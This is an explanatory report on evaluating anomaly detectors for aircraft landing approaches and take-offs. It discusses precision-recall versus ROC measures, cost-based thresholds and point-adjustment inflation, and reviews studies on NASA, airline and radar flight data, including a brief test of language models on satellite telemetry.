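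In the 12 invented approaches used earlier to illustrate thresholds, the events scored 13, 17, 21 and 30, and the ordinary approaches scored 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 19. Pairing each event with each ordinary approach gives 32 pairs, and the event scores higher in 29 of them, so the ROC area is 29/32, or 0.91.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. A common way to calculate the area under it is to lower the threshold to each event's score in turn and average the precision at those points. Here precision is 100% at thresholds of 30 and 21, 75% at 17 and 67% at 13, which gives an area of 0.85.

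Now suppose there are 100 times as many ordinary approaches, with the same spread of scores, but still only four events. The ROC area stays at 0.91 because each axis of the ROC plot is a share within one class, so the base rate does not affect it. But 100 ordinary approaches now score 19, so precision at a threshold of 17 falls from 75% to about 3%. The precision-recall area drops to 0.51.

A detector can therefore have a very high ROC area even when most of its alarms are false. If the detector in the 100,000-approach example produced scores that followed bell curves of equal width for events and for ordinary flights, its ROC area would be about 0.98, yet five out of six alarms would be false. The same gap appears in real data, though not from aircraft. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) ran six detectors on 250 time series in which, typically, 0.34% of the points were anomalous. With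 the best detector on each series, the median ROC area was 0.99 and the median precision-recall area was 0.51.

Much of the area under the ROC curve also comes from thresholds that no airline would use. At 1,600 flights a day, a team with time to investigate 16 false alarms a day needs a false-alarm rate of about 1%, so the other 99% of the plot's width is irrelevant to that team.

It is tempting to conclude that researchers should always use the precision-recall area when events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue against this. They prove that the two areas are closely related:

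ROC area = 1 − E[f(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − b) × E[f(t) / a(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen event, f(t) is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t, a(t) is the share of all flights flagged at that threshold, and E is the average over events. Dividing by a(t) gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where the detector flags few flights. This weighting suits an analyst who has time to review only the 20 highest scores, but it is less suitable for a cockpit warning, because when misses are very dangerous, raising the scores of low-ranked events helps most.

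McDermott and colleagues also show that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour groups with higher base rates. An airline that used it to choose a model might get one that works well at airports where unstable approaches are common and poorly at airports where they are rare.

Lyu recommends precision-recall measures, mainly to guard against lucky results. A single set of random scores reached 90% of the best real detector's ROC area on only 4% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, random scores reached that threshold on 60% of the series, compared with 8% when the measure was precision-recall area. This matters if researchers try many random seeds and publish the best run.

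*Resolving power* (2023) explains that when one detector is better at every threshold, both areas give the same ranking, so the choice of area matters less. It also warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and events are rare. An airline deciding whether to use a detector can learn more from recall and the false-alarm rate at the intended threshold, together with the airline's own base rate, than from either area.

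### Choosing a threshold when a miss costs more

Suppose a missed event costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost per approach is:

expected cost = b·(1 − r)·C_miss + (1 − b)·f·C_false

The best threshold minimizes this sum. The next table uses the same 100,000 approaches with 500 events and adds two possible thresholds for the invented detector. Totals are measured in false alarms, so a miss weighted at 50 is as bad as 50 false alarms.

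| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | If 50 | If 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.4% | **2,398** | 10,398 | 40,398 |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 2,990 | **6,990** | 21,990 |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 10,200 | 11,200 | **14,950** |

The middle threshold is the best choice if a miss is between about 16 and 106 times as bad as a false alarm. An airline therefore doesn't need an exact ratio, which would be hard to estimate. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the low threshold is the best choice even though its precision is under 5%, so low precision doesn't always mean that a detector is badly set.

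If a model gives a genuine probability of an event, the alarm threshold can be calculated directly. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets it at C_false / (C_false + C_miss). If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag any approach with at least a 1 in 51 chance of containing an event. Reconstruction errors are not probabilities, so most of the detectors described earlier would need a table like the one above, built from labelled flights.

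The base rate matters as much as the costs. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the solution depends only on the ratio between the two classes' values of base rate times cost. If events became ten times rarer, the right threshold for a miss costing 200 would be the one that is right for a miss costing about 20 now, and the airline should move from the low threshold to the middle one.

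The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, which is probably wrong at high volumes. Axelsson expected that if precision was low, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms and would then miss the real ones too.

### Time steps, windows and flights

A false-alarm rate of 2% could mean 2% of seconds, 2% of windows or 2% of flights, which are very different results. Suppose a detector slides a 15-second window along a 160-second approach, one second at a time, producing 146 scores. If each window of an ordinary approach had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 95% of ordinary approaches would have at least one. If the false alarms all fell on the same few flights, the share could be as low as 2%. Because the windows overlap, the true share should lie between these two figures. With independent windows, limiting false alarms to 2% of flights would require a rate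 of about 0.014% per window.

The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. If 1% of approaches contain an anomalous event, and each event lasts 20 seconds of a 160-second approach, only 0.125% of the seconds are anomalous.

Counting by time step also gives long events more influence. For example, a dataset might contain ten events, one lasting 60 seconds and nine lasting 5 seconds each. A detector flags all of the long event, none of the short ones, and two ordinary moments of one second each. Recall is 57% and precision is 97% when counted by time step. When counted by event, recall is 10% and only one alarm in three is real. An airline would care about the event figures, since its analysts investigate each alarm as a whole.

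A study should therefore state the unit in which it counts alarms, and a reader should convert the results to flights before estimating an analyst's workload. That conversion requires flight-by-flight results, because the rate per window does not show how false alarms cluster within flights.

### Point adjustment

Point adjustment is a scoring convention that credits a detector with a whole event if it flags any point in that event. The reasoning is that one alert may be enough for someone to act. Researchers apply the adjustment to the detector's output before calculating precision and recall by time step.

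They often combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the adjustment raises the precision of the same predictions from 0.75 to 0.92, their recall from 0.2 to 0.79 and their F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. The adjustment adds correct detections and leaves the number of false alarms unchanged, so it can never lower the score.

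Random scores benefit from the adjustment because a long event gives many chances for a hit. Suppose a detector flags 1% of time steps at random, events last 300 steps, and 5% of all steps are anomalous. The chance of flagging at least one step in an event is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. One flagged step counts the whole event as detected, so adjusted recall is also about 95%. Adjusted precision is about 83%, and F1 is 0.89. Without the adjustment, recall is 1%, precision is 5% and F1 is under 0.02.

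Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, tested this on five widely used datasets. They compared random scores, averaged over five runs, with seven published methods, and used the thresholds that gave the best results.

| Dataset | Random scores, F1 without adjustment | Random scores, F1 with adjustment | Best published method, F1 with adjustment |
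|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 0.216 | 0.969 | 0.935 |
| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.109 | 0.965 | 0.855 |
| NASA spacecraft (MSL) | 0.190 | 0.931 | 0.927 |
| NASA spacecraft (SMAP) | 0.227 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| Server machines (SMD) | 0.080 | 0.804 | 0.944 |

Random scores beat all seven methods on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server data, where the events were shorter, about 90 time steps on average. Even without the adjustment, an untrained network outperformed five of the seven trained methods on the water-treatment data, with an F1 of 0.789.

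The same arithmetic applies to any detector that scores time steps or sliding windows, although none of these datasets contains landing approaches. With the same 1% random flagging, a 10-second event sampled once a second would be counted as detected only about 10% of the time, so the inflation should be smaller for brief events. The adjustment does not apply to a detector that gives one score to a whole approach, as NASA's CVAE does.

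Point adjustment also hides detection delays. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) shows that adjusted recall is the same whether a detector flags the beginning of an event or only a later part. Such delays matter a great deal in a cockpit, though little in a review held weeks afterwards.

Several alternatives reduce these problems. Kim and colleagues propose crediting the whole event only if the detector flags more than a chosen percentage of it. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) favours counting each event once, whatever its length, because a long detected event can otherwise keep precision at 0.8 despite two false alarms. It also describes a limit on detection delay, which *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) notes makes it much harder for random guesses to score well.

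Newer measures can be lenient too. The affiliation F1 score gives credit for alarms that are close in time to an event, and Lyu found that a single set of random scores typically achieved 0.68 on it. The simplest safeguard is to publish a random detector's score beside the real detector's, using the same data and scoring rule for both.

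## Tests on landing approaches labelled by experts

When every approach in a test is labelled, researchers can count both missed events and false alarms, which is not possible in an airline's routine review. NASA researchers and a University of Florida group have each run such tests on NASA's public DASHlink data. The data contain about 99,000 approaches, according to Matthews in *Curated 4 Class Anomaly Detection Data Set*, each covering 160 seconds around the moment when the aircraft passes 1,000 feet. Each approach is labelled nominal, high speed, high path (too high for that point in the approach) or late flaps.

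### How the approaches got their labels

Juarez Garcia, Beres and colleagues report in *Multiclass Flight Anomaly Detection Using Sensor Fusion Based on Dempster-Shafer Theory* that three rules define the anomalies. The table gives the rules and the share of approaches in each class. Its last column describes a smaller set that Memarzadeh and colleagues prepared for their own models.

| Class | Rule | Public set (99,837 approaches) | NASA's smaller set (30,522) |
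|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | None of the three anomalies | 89.9% | 66.7% |
| High speed | Airspeed minus target speed is two standard deviations above nominal | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| High path | Height is two standard deviations above nominal at the same point in time | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Late flaps | Flaps extend 60 seconds later than nominal | 1.0% | 3.2% |

Experts helped to produce the labels, and Akbari Asanjan and colleagues report that independent experts validated the anomalies. But software can apply rules this simple, so probably no one judged all 99,837 approaches one by one. The tests therefore measure how well a model recovers three known rules, which exceedance detection could apply directly. This is still a useful check on models trained without those rules.

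The speed and path rules are also statistical. They depend on how much ordinary flights vary, whereas a stabilised-approach policy sets a fixed limit such as VREF plus 20 knots, so an airline might accept some approaches labelled high-speed.

The smaller set appears to contain nearly all the anomalies in the public set but less than a quarter of its nominal flights. High-speed approaches make up 22.9% of the smaller set, or about 6,990 flights, and 7.0% of the public set, or about 7,010. The counts for the other two anomaly classes are almost as close, but the smaller set has only about 20,400 nominal flights, compared with about 89,800 in the public set. The same detector would therefore raise about 4.4 times as many false alarms per correct alarm on the public set.

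Memarzadeh and colleagues also limited each landing approach to at most one type of anomaly, to simplify validation. Real approaches can be both too high and too fast, because a crew that is too high may have to descend steeply, which makes it hard to slow down.

Memarzadeh and colleagues state that the 160-second window ends just after 500 feet, but Juarez Garcia and colleagues put the end at touchdown, an average of 93 seconds after the aircraft passes 1,000 feet. A descent from 1,000 feet to the runway takes about 80 seconds, so the 93-second average fits a window ending at touchdown much better than one ending near 500 feet. The public set may therefore include the last 500 feet.

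### Autoencoders with and without Fourier features

The most detailed results for unsupervised models come from the January 2026 study by Akbari Asanjan and colleagues, who used 16,000 of the approaches and ten variables. They compared a plain convolutional autoencoder with NASA's variational version, the CVAE, and tested each with random Fourier features and with features whose weights are adjusted during training. All the models had the same number of inputs and parameters, so network size cannot explain the differences. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

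| Model | Late flaps: precision | Late flaps: recall | High path: precision | High path: recall | High speed: precision | High speed: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 50.3 | 53.5 | 39.1 | 10.5 | 50.1 | 5.0 |
| Plain, random Fourier | 59.0 | 84.9 | 57.2 | 30.7 | 54.2 | 7.5 |
| Plain, trained Fourier | 62.5 | 83.8 | 56.0 | 28.6 | 54.3 | 8.6 |
| CVAE | 62.2 | 59.5 | 41.0 | 11.7 | 51.0 | 5.1 |
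| CVAE, random Fourier | 63.3 | 78.4 | 58.9 | 30.9 | 53.2 | 6.9 |
| CVAE, trained Fourier | 60.9 | 72.4 | 55.5 | 26.5 | 54.2 | 8.3 |

Of 100 approaches with late flaps, the plain autoencoder missed about 46 and the version with random Fourier features missed 15. The second version also had higher precision. Lowering the threshold alone would not usually raise precision, so the features probably made the scores better at separating late-flap approaches from nominal ones.

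The models did much worse on the other two classes than on late-flap approaches. Even the best model missed 69% of high-path approaches, and every model missed more than 91% of high-speed ones.

The precision figures depend on the mix of flights in the test. If that mix resembled NASA's smaller set, 59% precision for late flaps would correspond to about 25% on the public set.

The researchers also compared how the models learned each variable on nominal and anomalous flights. For late flaps, the clearest differences with random Fourier features were in airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. For high-path approaches, the CVAE with these features showed differences in angle of attack, pitch, engine speed and wind speed. Wind may simply accompany high approaches at certain airports, so a model that relied on it could do worse elsewhere. The study did not test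 this.

### Why the models miss fast approaches

Akbari Asanjan and colleagues show that the plain autoencoder behaved much the same on nominal and high-speed flights for every variable. With trained Fourier features, differences appeared in airspeed and pitch, but recall reached only 8.6%. These results do not establish why detection failed.

Other researchers also found high-speed approaches hard to identify. Memarzadeh and colleagues describe them as similar to nominal approaches and say they are harder to distinguish from nominal approaches than the other two anomalies are. Juarez Garcia and colleagues found that their classifier labelled many high-speed approaches as nominal, and they hypothesize that the patterns in the two classes are not distinct enough.

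One possible cause is that the label depends on target speed, which is not in NASA's list of the 20 variables. At 150 knots, a heavy aircraft with a target of 145 knots is 5 knots above its target, while a lighter one with a target of 125 knots is 25 knots above. A model would have to infer the target from clues such as angle of attack and engine speed.

That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. NASA's active-learning method, SALAD, reached 75% accuracy on the speed class after experts had labelled about 310 approaches. It used 19 variables, probably drawn from the same 20. If so, those variables contain enough information for a model with some labelled examples to recognise most high-speed approaches. The ten variables in the 2026 study may contain less information.

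Reconstruction error may also be a poor measure for this anomaly, because most of the usual relationships between variables can still hold when an aircraft stays 20 knots fast all the way down. Late flaps disturb the relationship between speed, flap position and angle of attack. This would explain why the same models find late flaps more easily, but nobody has tested the explanation directly on these data.

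With a recall of 5%, the detector was nearly useless for this class at the threshold tested. Recall also depends on the threshold, so the scores may still contain some information about speed.

### Training on nominal flights only

NASA's widely quoted results for the original CVAE come from take-offs, not landings. Memarzadeh and colleagues tested it on the first 60 seconds of the take-offs described earlier, some of which had an abnormal drop in airspeed. On average, its precision was about 24% higher and its recall about 26% higher than those of a clustering method and a kernel method.

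The CVAE's precision was still poor. *Anomaly detection in aeronautics data with quantum-compatible discrete deep generative model* (Templin, 2023) reports 31% precision and 53% recall for it on take-offs, so about seven in ten alarms were false and the model missed nearly half of the anomalies. In their slides on the model, Memarzadeh and colleagues list "a high number of false positives and low reliability" among its drawbacks.

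Training the CVAE only on nominal flights raised precision by 36.8 percentage points and recall by 27.3, according to the same slides. The slides cite the 2020 CVAE study for these gains, and the flight data in that study are the take-offs. Adding the gains to the scores Templin quotes implies precision of about 68% and recall of about 80%. An earlier version of the study reported both gains as about 25%, so their exact size is less certain than the fact that both scores improved.

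Trained only on nominal data, the CVAE came within about 10% of a supervised model on both measures, which is a strong result for a method that needs no labelled anomalies during training. However, this doesn't show that an airline would gain as much on landing approaches.

Templin later tested upgraded models on 27,346 take-offs, of which 657 had an airspeed drop of more than 20 knots. The two best models had precision of 56–58% and recall of 78–82%. The models trained without labels, but the researchers used labelled flights to choose settings such as β, the weight on the code penalty. With other settings, the F1 score ranged from about 0.20 to 0.54, compared with 0.66 or slightly more for the best two. Templin acknowledges that such tuning overstates the performance to expect where no labelled flights are available, as is often the case in aviation.

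The models also did much worse on a second set of 2,681 take-offs, although the anomaly and the variables were the same. Their average F1 fell from about 0.61 to 0.35, and further training on the new data raised it only to 0.41. Templin had reset the threshold using the new data, so an outdated threshold cannot explain the drop. The test half contained only about 28 anomalies, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a drop this large is a warning to any airline planning to use a model trained on another operator's flights.

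Templin also retuned and retrained one of the models and tested it on approaches with late flaps. Precision was 59.1% and recall 64.7%, close to the CVAE's scores in the 2026 study. Both studies used ten variables and the same kind of anomaly, and may have used many of the same flights, so their similar scores are weak evidence that the result would hold at another airline.

### Using a few hundred labels

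Memarzadeh and colleagues trained RESAD, NASA's semi-supervised classifier, on 18,313 approaches and tested it on a separate 6,105, with each class making up the same share as in NASA's smaller set.

In experiments with 100 to 1,000 labelled approaches, RESAD was clearly more accurate than a fully supervised model but only slightly better than two simpler semi-supervised models. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from using the unlabelled flights rather than from RESAD's particular design. However, RESAD would leave experts fewer doubtful flights to review. With 1,000 labels, it classed about 570 of the test approaches as uncertain, compared with 1,350 for the closest alternative.

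SALAD goes a step further and chooses which approaches the experts should label next. Memarzadeh and colleagues started with 40 labelled approaches, ten from each class, and added 40 more in each of 20 rounds. They compared four ways of choosing:

- at random
- by entropy, which picks the flights whose class is least certain
- by disagreement, which picks flights that slightly altered copies of the network classify differently but confidently
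- by clustering, which first picks from the group of uncertain flights and later spreads its choices across all the groups

The clustering strategy did best overall. Averaged over 20 simulations, it reached 75% accuracy with 200 labels and passed 85% with 600, which is 2.4% of the training data. Random choice was much worse on high-path and late-flap approaches because it rarely selected any to label.

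If accuracy counts every approach equally, a classifier that labelled every approach nominal would score 66.7%. The 75% score would be only about eight points better, but 85% would be a substantial improvement.

In these simulations, the software used the existing labels as the expert's answers, and no person reviewed any flights. Real experts take time and, as Memarzadeh and colleagues point out, may disagree about the same event. An airline might therefore need more than 600 reviews to get the same result.

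### Ordinal patterns before 1,000 feet

Juarez Garcia and colleagues wanted a method that pilots could interpret more easily than a deep network and that gave a warning before the aircraft reached 1,000 feet. Their classifier uses ordinal patterns, which record the order of several variables by size. Four variables have 24 possible orders. After scaling, for example, airspeed might be the highest of the four at one second and pitch the highest a few seconds later.

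The researchers picked 20 combinations of four variables. For each combination and each second, they counted how often each ordering of the four variables occurred in each class. A new landing approach then received 20 sets of class scores, one from each combination. The researchers merged these scores using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence, which gave less weight to combinations whose evidence was less certain.

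The training set had about 760 approaches from each class, and the test set had about 190 from each. The overall F1 was 0.41 at 160 seconds before landing and 0.58 at 100 seconds, a few seconds before the average aircraft passed 1,000 feet. Random guessing among four equally common classes would score about 0.25. A simple majority vote among the 20 combinations reached 0.54, so the more elaborate weighting helped only a little.

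High speed was again the hardest class, with an F1 of 0.36 at 100 seconds, against 0.65 for high path and 0.63 for late flaps. Majority voting did better on high speed, at 0.45. Judging from the published scores, the weighted classifier detected about a quarter of high-speed approaches and roughly 70% of the other two anomalies.

The same scores imply that it labelled roughly 30% of nominal approaches as anomalous. Given the public set's mix of nominal and anomalous approaches, about three quarters of its alarms would be false even if it flagged every anomalous approach. That would be a serious problem for a cockpit warning, but the patterns might still help analysts study what happens before an unstable approach.

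In earlier work, the group used four sensors and only separated stable from unstable approaches. It predicted unstable approaches 30 seconds ahead with 86% recall and 70% accuracy, and one minute ahead with 73% recall and 69% accuracy. These scores are not directly comparable with those for predicting which of three anomalies will occur, which is a harder task.

### Language models on spacecraft data

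Large language models need no training on an airline's own flights, so they are attractive where labels are scarce. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, on satellite rather than aircraft data in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software*. The benchmark uses simulated satellite telemetry with faults inserted into star sensors and gyroscopes, and a separate case study uses a real satellite fault from July 2022.

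The researchers tried two methods. In one, they gave the model a window of numbers and asked which points were anomalous. In the other, the model forecast the next values, and they counted a large forecasting error as an anomaly. Forecasting worked better on average, as one might expect of models that learn by predicting what comes next.

Forecasting classified about 70% of windows correctly with a single variable. With several variables, the two methods scored between 41% and 57%, close to random guessing. A conventional detector trained on normal telemetry had average F1 scores above 0.9 on these multivariate tasks, while neither language model averaged more than 0.57. With a single variable, however, both language models averaged 0.71 and the conventional detector averaged 0.32.

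In the real fault, Qwen3 raised an alarm promptly but also gave two false alarms earlier in the recording. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt removed the false alarms. Adding a retrieved window of similar normal data instead produced a longer false alarm, which lasted more than four minutes.

A landing approach also has many related variables, so the poor multivariate results are relevant to aviation. But we cannot estimate from this test how often a language model would miss an unstable approach, because the test used only 5 to 10 seconds of multivariate telemetry at a time, far less than the 160 seconds in NASA's approach windows. Both models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

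### Hazards without labels

Of these tests, a second SALAD experiment comes closest to presenting the model with an unknown hazard. Memarzadeh and colleagues started with five nominal and five high-speed approaches and hid the other two classes, high-path and late-flap, from the model. In each round, the software selected ten more approaches and revealed their labels. The model could add a hidden class once the software had selected an approach from it.

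The clustering and disagreement strategies reached 60% accuracy on all three anomaly classes after 130 to 180 labels. Random selection needed about 420 labels for high path and 460 for late flaps to reach the same accuracy. Choosing flights carefully can therefore show an expert a new type of event much sooner. No strategy was best for everything, since disagreement reached high accuracy faster on the two hidden classes but never reached 75% on high speed.

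The researchers already had labels for the two classes hidden from the model, and both are well-known signs of an unstable approach. The experiment also assumes that an expert would recognise a new hazard as soon as the software selected an example. The software might never select a hazard that looks ordinary in the recorded variables, or an expert might call it nominal.

In all the labelled tests, recall covers only the hazards that someone has labelled. A detector could find every late-flap approach in the public set and still miss most hazards of kinds the labels do not cover. Templin notes that the labelled anomalies may not be the only ones in the data, and that the true number of operationally significant anomalies in the take-off set is unknown.

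Missing labels can also make a detector look worse than it is. The public set has classes for approaches that are too fast or too high, but none for those that are too slow or too low. Under its rules, an aircraft flying dangerously slowly with its flaps set on time would count as nominal, and flagging it would count as a false alarm.

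## Airline and radar data reviewed by experts after the fact

Most airline flights have no labels, so researchers often run a detector on ordinary operations and ask experts to judge the flights it flags. The experts can count false alarms, and they may recognise hazards that no existing label covers. But they see few or none of the flights the detector did not flag, so this design gives little evidence about missed events.

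### An outlier detector and six approach rules

Jasra, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection*, compared several detectors on 674 landings at Detroit by one aircraft. The records come from a public NASA collection of airline flights from 2001–2003 and 2010. For each flight, they used 132 parameters at 16 samples a second over the three minutes before touchdown, about 380,000 numbers in total. They left out changing weather variables because they expected any effect of weather on the flying to appear in the other parameters.

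The method they favour starts from the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the data are around a flight with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours:

score = average density around the neighbours / density around the flight

An LOF score of 1 means that a flight has as many similar flights around it as its neighbours do. With a threshold of 1, LOF flagged 115 flights, many of which experts considered ordinary. The researchers' "hybrid" version sets the threshold by Tukey's method, usually the upper quartile plus 1.5 times the gap between the upper and lower quartiles. This raised the threshold to about 1.4 and cut the alarms to 26.

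Experts upheld 25 of the 26 alarms. Most involved unstable approaches that were too fast or too high, or approaches on which the crew configured the aircraft late. Others involved weather, engineering faults or operational difficulties. The one false alarm was an unusually short approach that followed standard procedures.

The researchers then used the 25 upheld flights to score every method, including two clustering methods, DBSCAN and K-means.

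| Method | Alarms | Real anomalies found (of 25) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid LOF | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Exceedance rules | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| DBSCAN | 55 | 21 | 34 |
| K-means | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Exceedance detection did nearly as well as hybrid LOF, and the three-flight difference is weak evidence that either is better. If the two methods were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one about a quarter of the time. The rules covered only six items: glide path, airspeed, descent rate, engine power, flaps and landing gear. An airline with more than 100 defined events might have caught some of the other three flights. Jasra and colleagues report a precision of 100% for the rules, which would mean the rules cleared all 90 normal flights in the test, but they also report that only 34 were cleared. The second figure is probably an error, since 34 is the number of false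 alarms from DBSCAN.

Two flights with an engine problem make a better case for hybrid LOF, because the researchers say conventional monitoring missed the problem. On 6 November 2002, the method flagged an aircraft landing at Minneapolis because engine three behaved differently from the others, though the crew flew a normal profile. The next day the method flagged the same aircraft at Detroit, where it arrived high and fast and the crew relied heavily on the air brakes to slow down. Experts thought the engine's slow throttle response warranted a thorough inspection.

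### How the researchers decided which flights were normal

The test set consisted of the 115 flights with LOF scores above 1 and excluded the other 559 landings. According to Jasra and colleagues, the 115 included every flight that any of the methods flagged. Experts first reviewed the 26 hybrid LOF alarms, then the 20 highest-scoring flights among the other 89. They found no anomalies in those 20, so the researchers presumed that the remaining 69, which had lower scores, were normal too.

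Hybrid LOF's 100% recall is therefore measured only against flights that LOF itself selected. A dangerous approach that scored below 1 could not have counted as a miss. The presumption also affects DBSCAN's results. All 34 of its false alarms were among the 89 flights below the hybrid threshold. Experts had individually reviewed only 20 of those 89, so at least 14 of the false alarms were flights they had not reviewed individually.

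The researchers describe the experts' analysis as "blindfold", but the experts began with the flights that hybrid LOF had flagged. Reviewers who know or guess that a flight was flagged may search harder for a fault and be more likely to call an oddity significant. Mixing flagged and unflagged flights in random order and hiding their scores would reduce this risk. The paper credits the validation to one of its authors, who worked for the company QuAero, and does not report how often reviewers disagreed.

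### Neural networks trained on another detector's labels

Jasra, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Deep Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection*, trained autoencoders on flights by three aircraft into Detroit, Minneapolis and Memphis. They used hybrid LOF to identify 2,189 normal flights among an initial 2,500, then used about 80% of those normal flights for training.

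Two of the models use self-attention, which lets a network weigh information from any moment in the flight when it processes another moment. One is a transformer, which relies on self-attention instead of carrying a memory forward step by step. The other adds a self-attention layer to an LSTM, which does carry a memory forward.

The researchers tested the models on 25 anomalous and 90 normal flights, apparently the same 115 as in the earlier study. The LSTM with self-attention found 24 of the 25 anomalies, the transformer 23 and a convolutional network 22. The exceedance rules also found 22. The plain LSTM and GRU models found 20.

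Both self-attention models have a published precision of 100%, meaning no false alarms. The text also reports no false alarms for the plain LSTM and GRU models, but the table gives a precision of 83%, which implies four false alarms.

The lack of false alarms is less impressive than it looks. The researchers set each model's threshold at its highest reconstruction error on normal flights. If the 90 normal test flights are the earlier ones, hybrid LOF had already classed 89 of them as normal, and those 89 were probably among the 2,189 flights used to train the models and set the thresholds. In that case, they could not have exceeded the thresholds.

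Because hybrid LOF was also used to choose the training data, any unsafe flight it missed would enter the training set as an example of normal flying. The test cannot reveal such misses because its list of real anomalies contains only flights that hybrid LOF had flagged. All 115 test flights also seem to have landed at Detroit, in which case the test provides little support for the claim that one model works across airports.

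In a 2019 study with the airline Iberia, *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Unknown Hazards detection during Approach Phase*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues used a clustering method to give outlier scores to 35,000 approaches to one runway at Barcelona. They then trained an LSTM autoencoder on the 12,011 approaches that scored zero and treated the other 22,989 as anomalies of varying severity. The autoencoder flagged more than 74% of those. Nearly two thirds of all the approaches were anomalies by this definition, so the 74% figure measures how far the two algorithms agree and is not an estimate of recall for unsafe approaches.

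### Correct alarms that do not concern the flying

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues tested their incremental clustering method on take-off data from 10,674 Boeing 777 flights by one airline. None of the flights had an incident or accident, and the data had no labels. The method sorts flights into common patterns, which it updates as new data arrive. With the outlier rate set at 0.1%, it flagged 14 flights that fitted none of these patterns.

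| What was unusual | Flights |
|---|---|
| High-energy take-off: high power for a fairly light aircraft, with a fast climb | 5 |
| Low-energy take-off: low power and a slow climb | 2 |
| Early flap change | 2 |
| Flap setting that did not match the rest of the flight's pattern, with a low climb | 1 |
| Late start of the take-off phase | 1 |
| Abnormal angle of attack | 3 |

The last three flights had large negative angle-of-attack readings at the start of the take-off phase. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a faulty sensor, a recording problem or another hardware or software fault may have caused them. If so, the alarms correctly flagged abnormal readings, but those readings were irrelevant to how the crews flew. An airline reviewing its pilots' technique would count these three as false alarms, so precision could be at most 11 in 14, or 79%. A maintenance department looking for faulty sensors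 might want only those three, which would put precision at 21%. Zhao and colleagues note that an airline interested only in pilot operations could filter out such readings beforehand.

Two of the three common patterns also merited investigation, because an expert from the airline saw signs of "double rotation" in them. Both had two peaks in pitch and two in vertical speed, which the third pattern lacked. The method could not flag this as an outlier because so many flights shared it, and the expert noticed it only by looking at the flights classified as normal.

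Fernández and colleagues also found miscalibrated sensors and data-decoding errors among their outliers. They set their threshold at the 95th percentile, which fixed the number of outliers at 1,750 of the 35,000 approaches. They published a detailed examination of only two of these outliers.

On one of the two flagged approaches, the aircraft was descending at 1,150 feet per minute at a height of about 1,000 feet, above the usual limit of 1,000 feet per minute. Fernández and colleagues thought a tailwind of about 11 knots was the best explanation. However, a tailwind of that strength adds only about 60 feet per minute on a three-degree path, so something else probably contributed. On the other approach, the crew disconnected the autopilot unusually early and did not fully extend the flaps. This flight exceeded no limits, and the researchers saw no particular hazard in it. Both flights were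 unusual, as flagged, but only the first met a common criterion for an unstable approach.

### Radar tracks

Unlike a single aircraft's recorder, radar data cover many airlines at once and show how close aircraft come to each other. But they contain much less detail about each flight, so reviewers often need other evidence to understand an alarm.

*Automated Discovery of Flight Track Anomalies* (Matthews, Nielsen and colleagues, 2014) applied NASA's Multiple Kernel Anomaly Detection to about 386,000 flights in the New York and Denver areas. The model used latitude, longitude, altitude and distance to the nearest aircraft over the last 30 nautical miles before landing. Analysts reviewed the alarms and passed about 90 flights to experts, who judged 33 operationally significant. The other 57 were statistically unusual, but the experts saw no significant safety risk in them.

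That is 37%, but it is not the detector's precision, because the analysts had chosen which alarms the experts saw. If the analysts mostly discarded harmless flights, the precision of the raw alarms was below 37%.

The researchers also consulted local controllers, existing FAA reports and, where available, radio recordings. At Newark, for example, a regional jet broke off its landing at the runway threshold even though its approach looked much like others that day. The recording showed that the pilot had found the aircraft "just too high". At LaGuardia, a jet closed to within 1.5 nautical miles of the aircraft ahead before the controller ordered a go-around. FAA reports had already captured that event, so the alarm was correct but gave the authorities little new information.

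A more useful discovery was a cargo flight that arrived at Kennedy airport late most nights. It often descended steeply close to the airport and made low-altitude turns to reach a convenient runway. The reviewers noted that some controllers might not know how best to handle the flight, and suggested that such findings could help facilities write a standard procedure.

NASA's later streaming prototype uses the CVAE autoencoder instead of the kernel method. It collects each aircraft's position, altitude and ground speed over the last 20 nautical miles before landing at 30 major US airports, according to July 2023 slides by Memarzadeh and colleagues.

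The two example alarms mentioned earlier come from these slides. A small business jet made the short turn to final at Philadelphia on 4 June 2023, and an Airbus A321 was possibly misaligned at Denver on 25 April 2023. Both are labelled "candidate", and Memarzadeh and colleagues state in their abstract for the talk that experts still need to review flagged flights. The slides include no expert verdict on either example and no count of alarms raised or upheld, so we cannot calculate precision.

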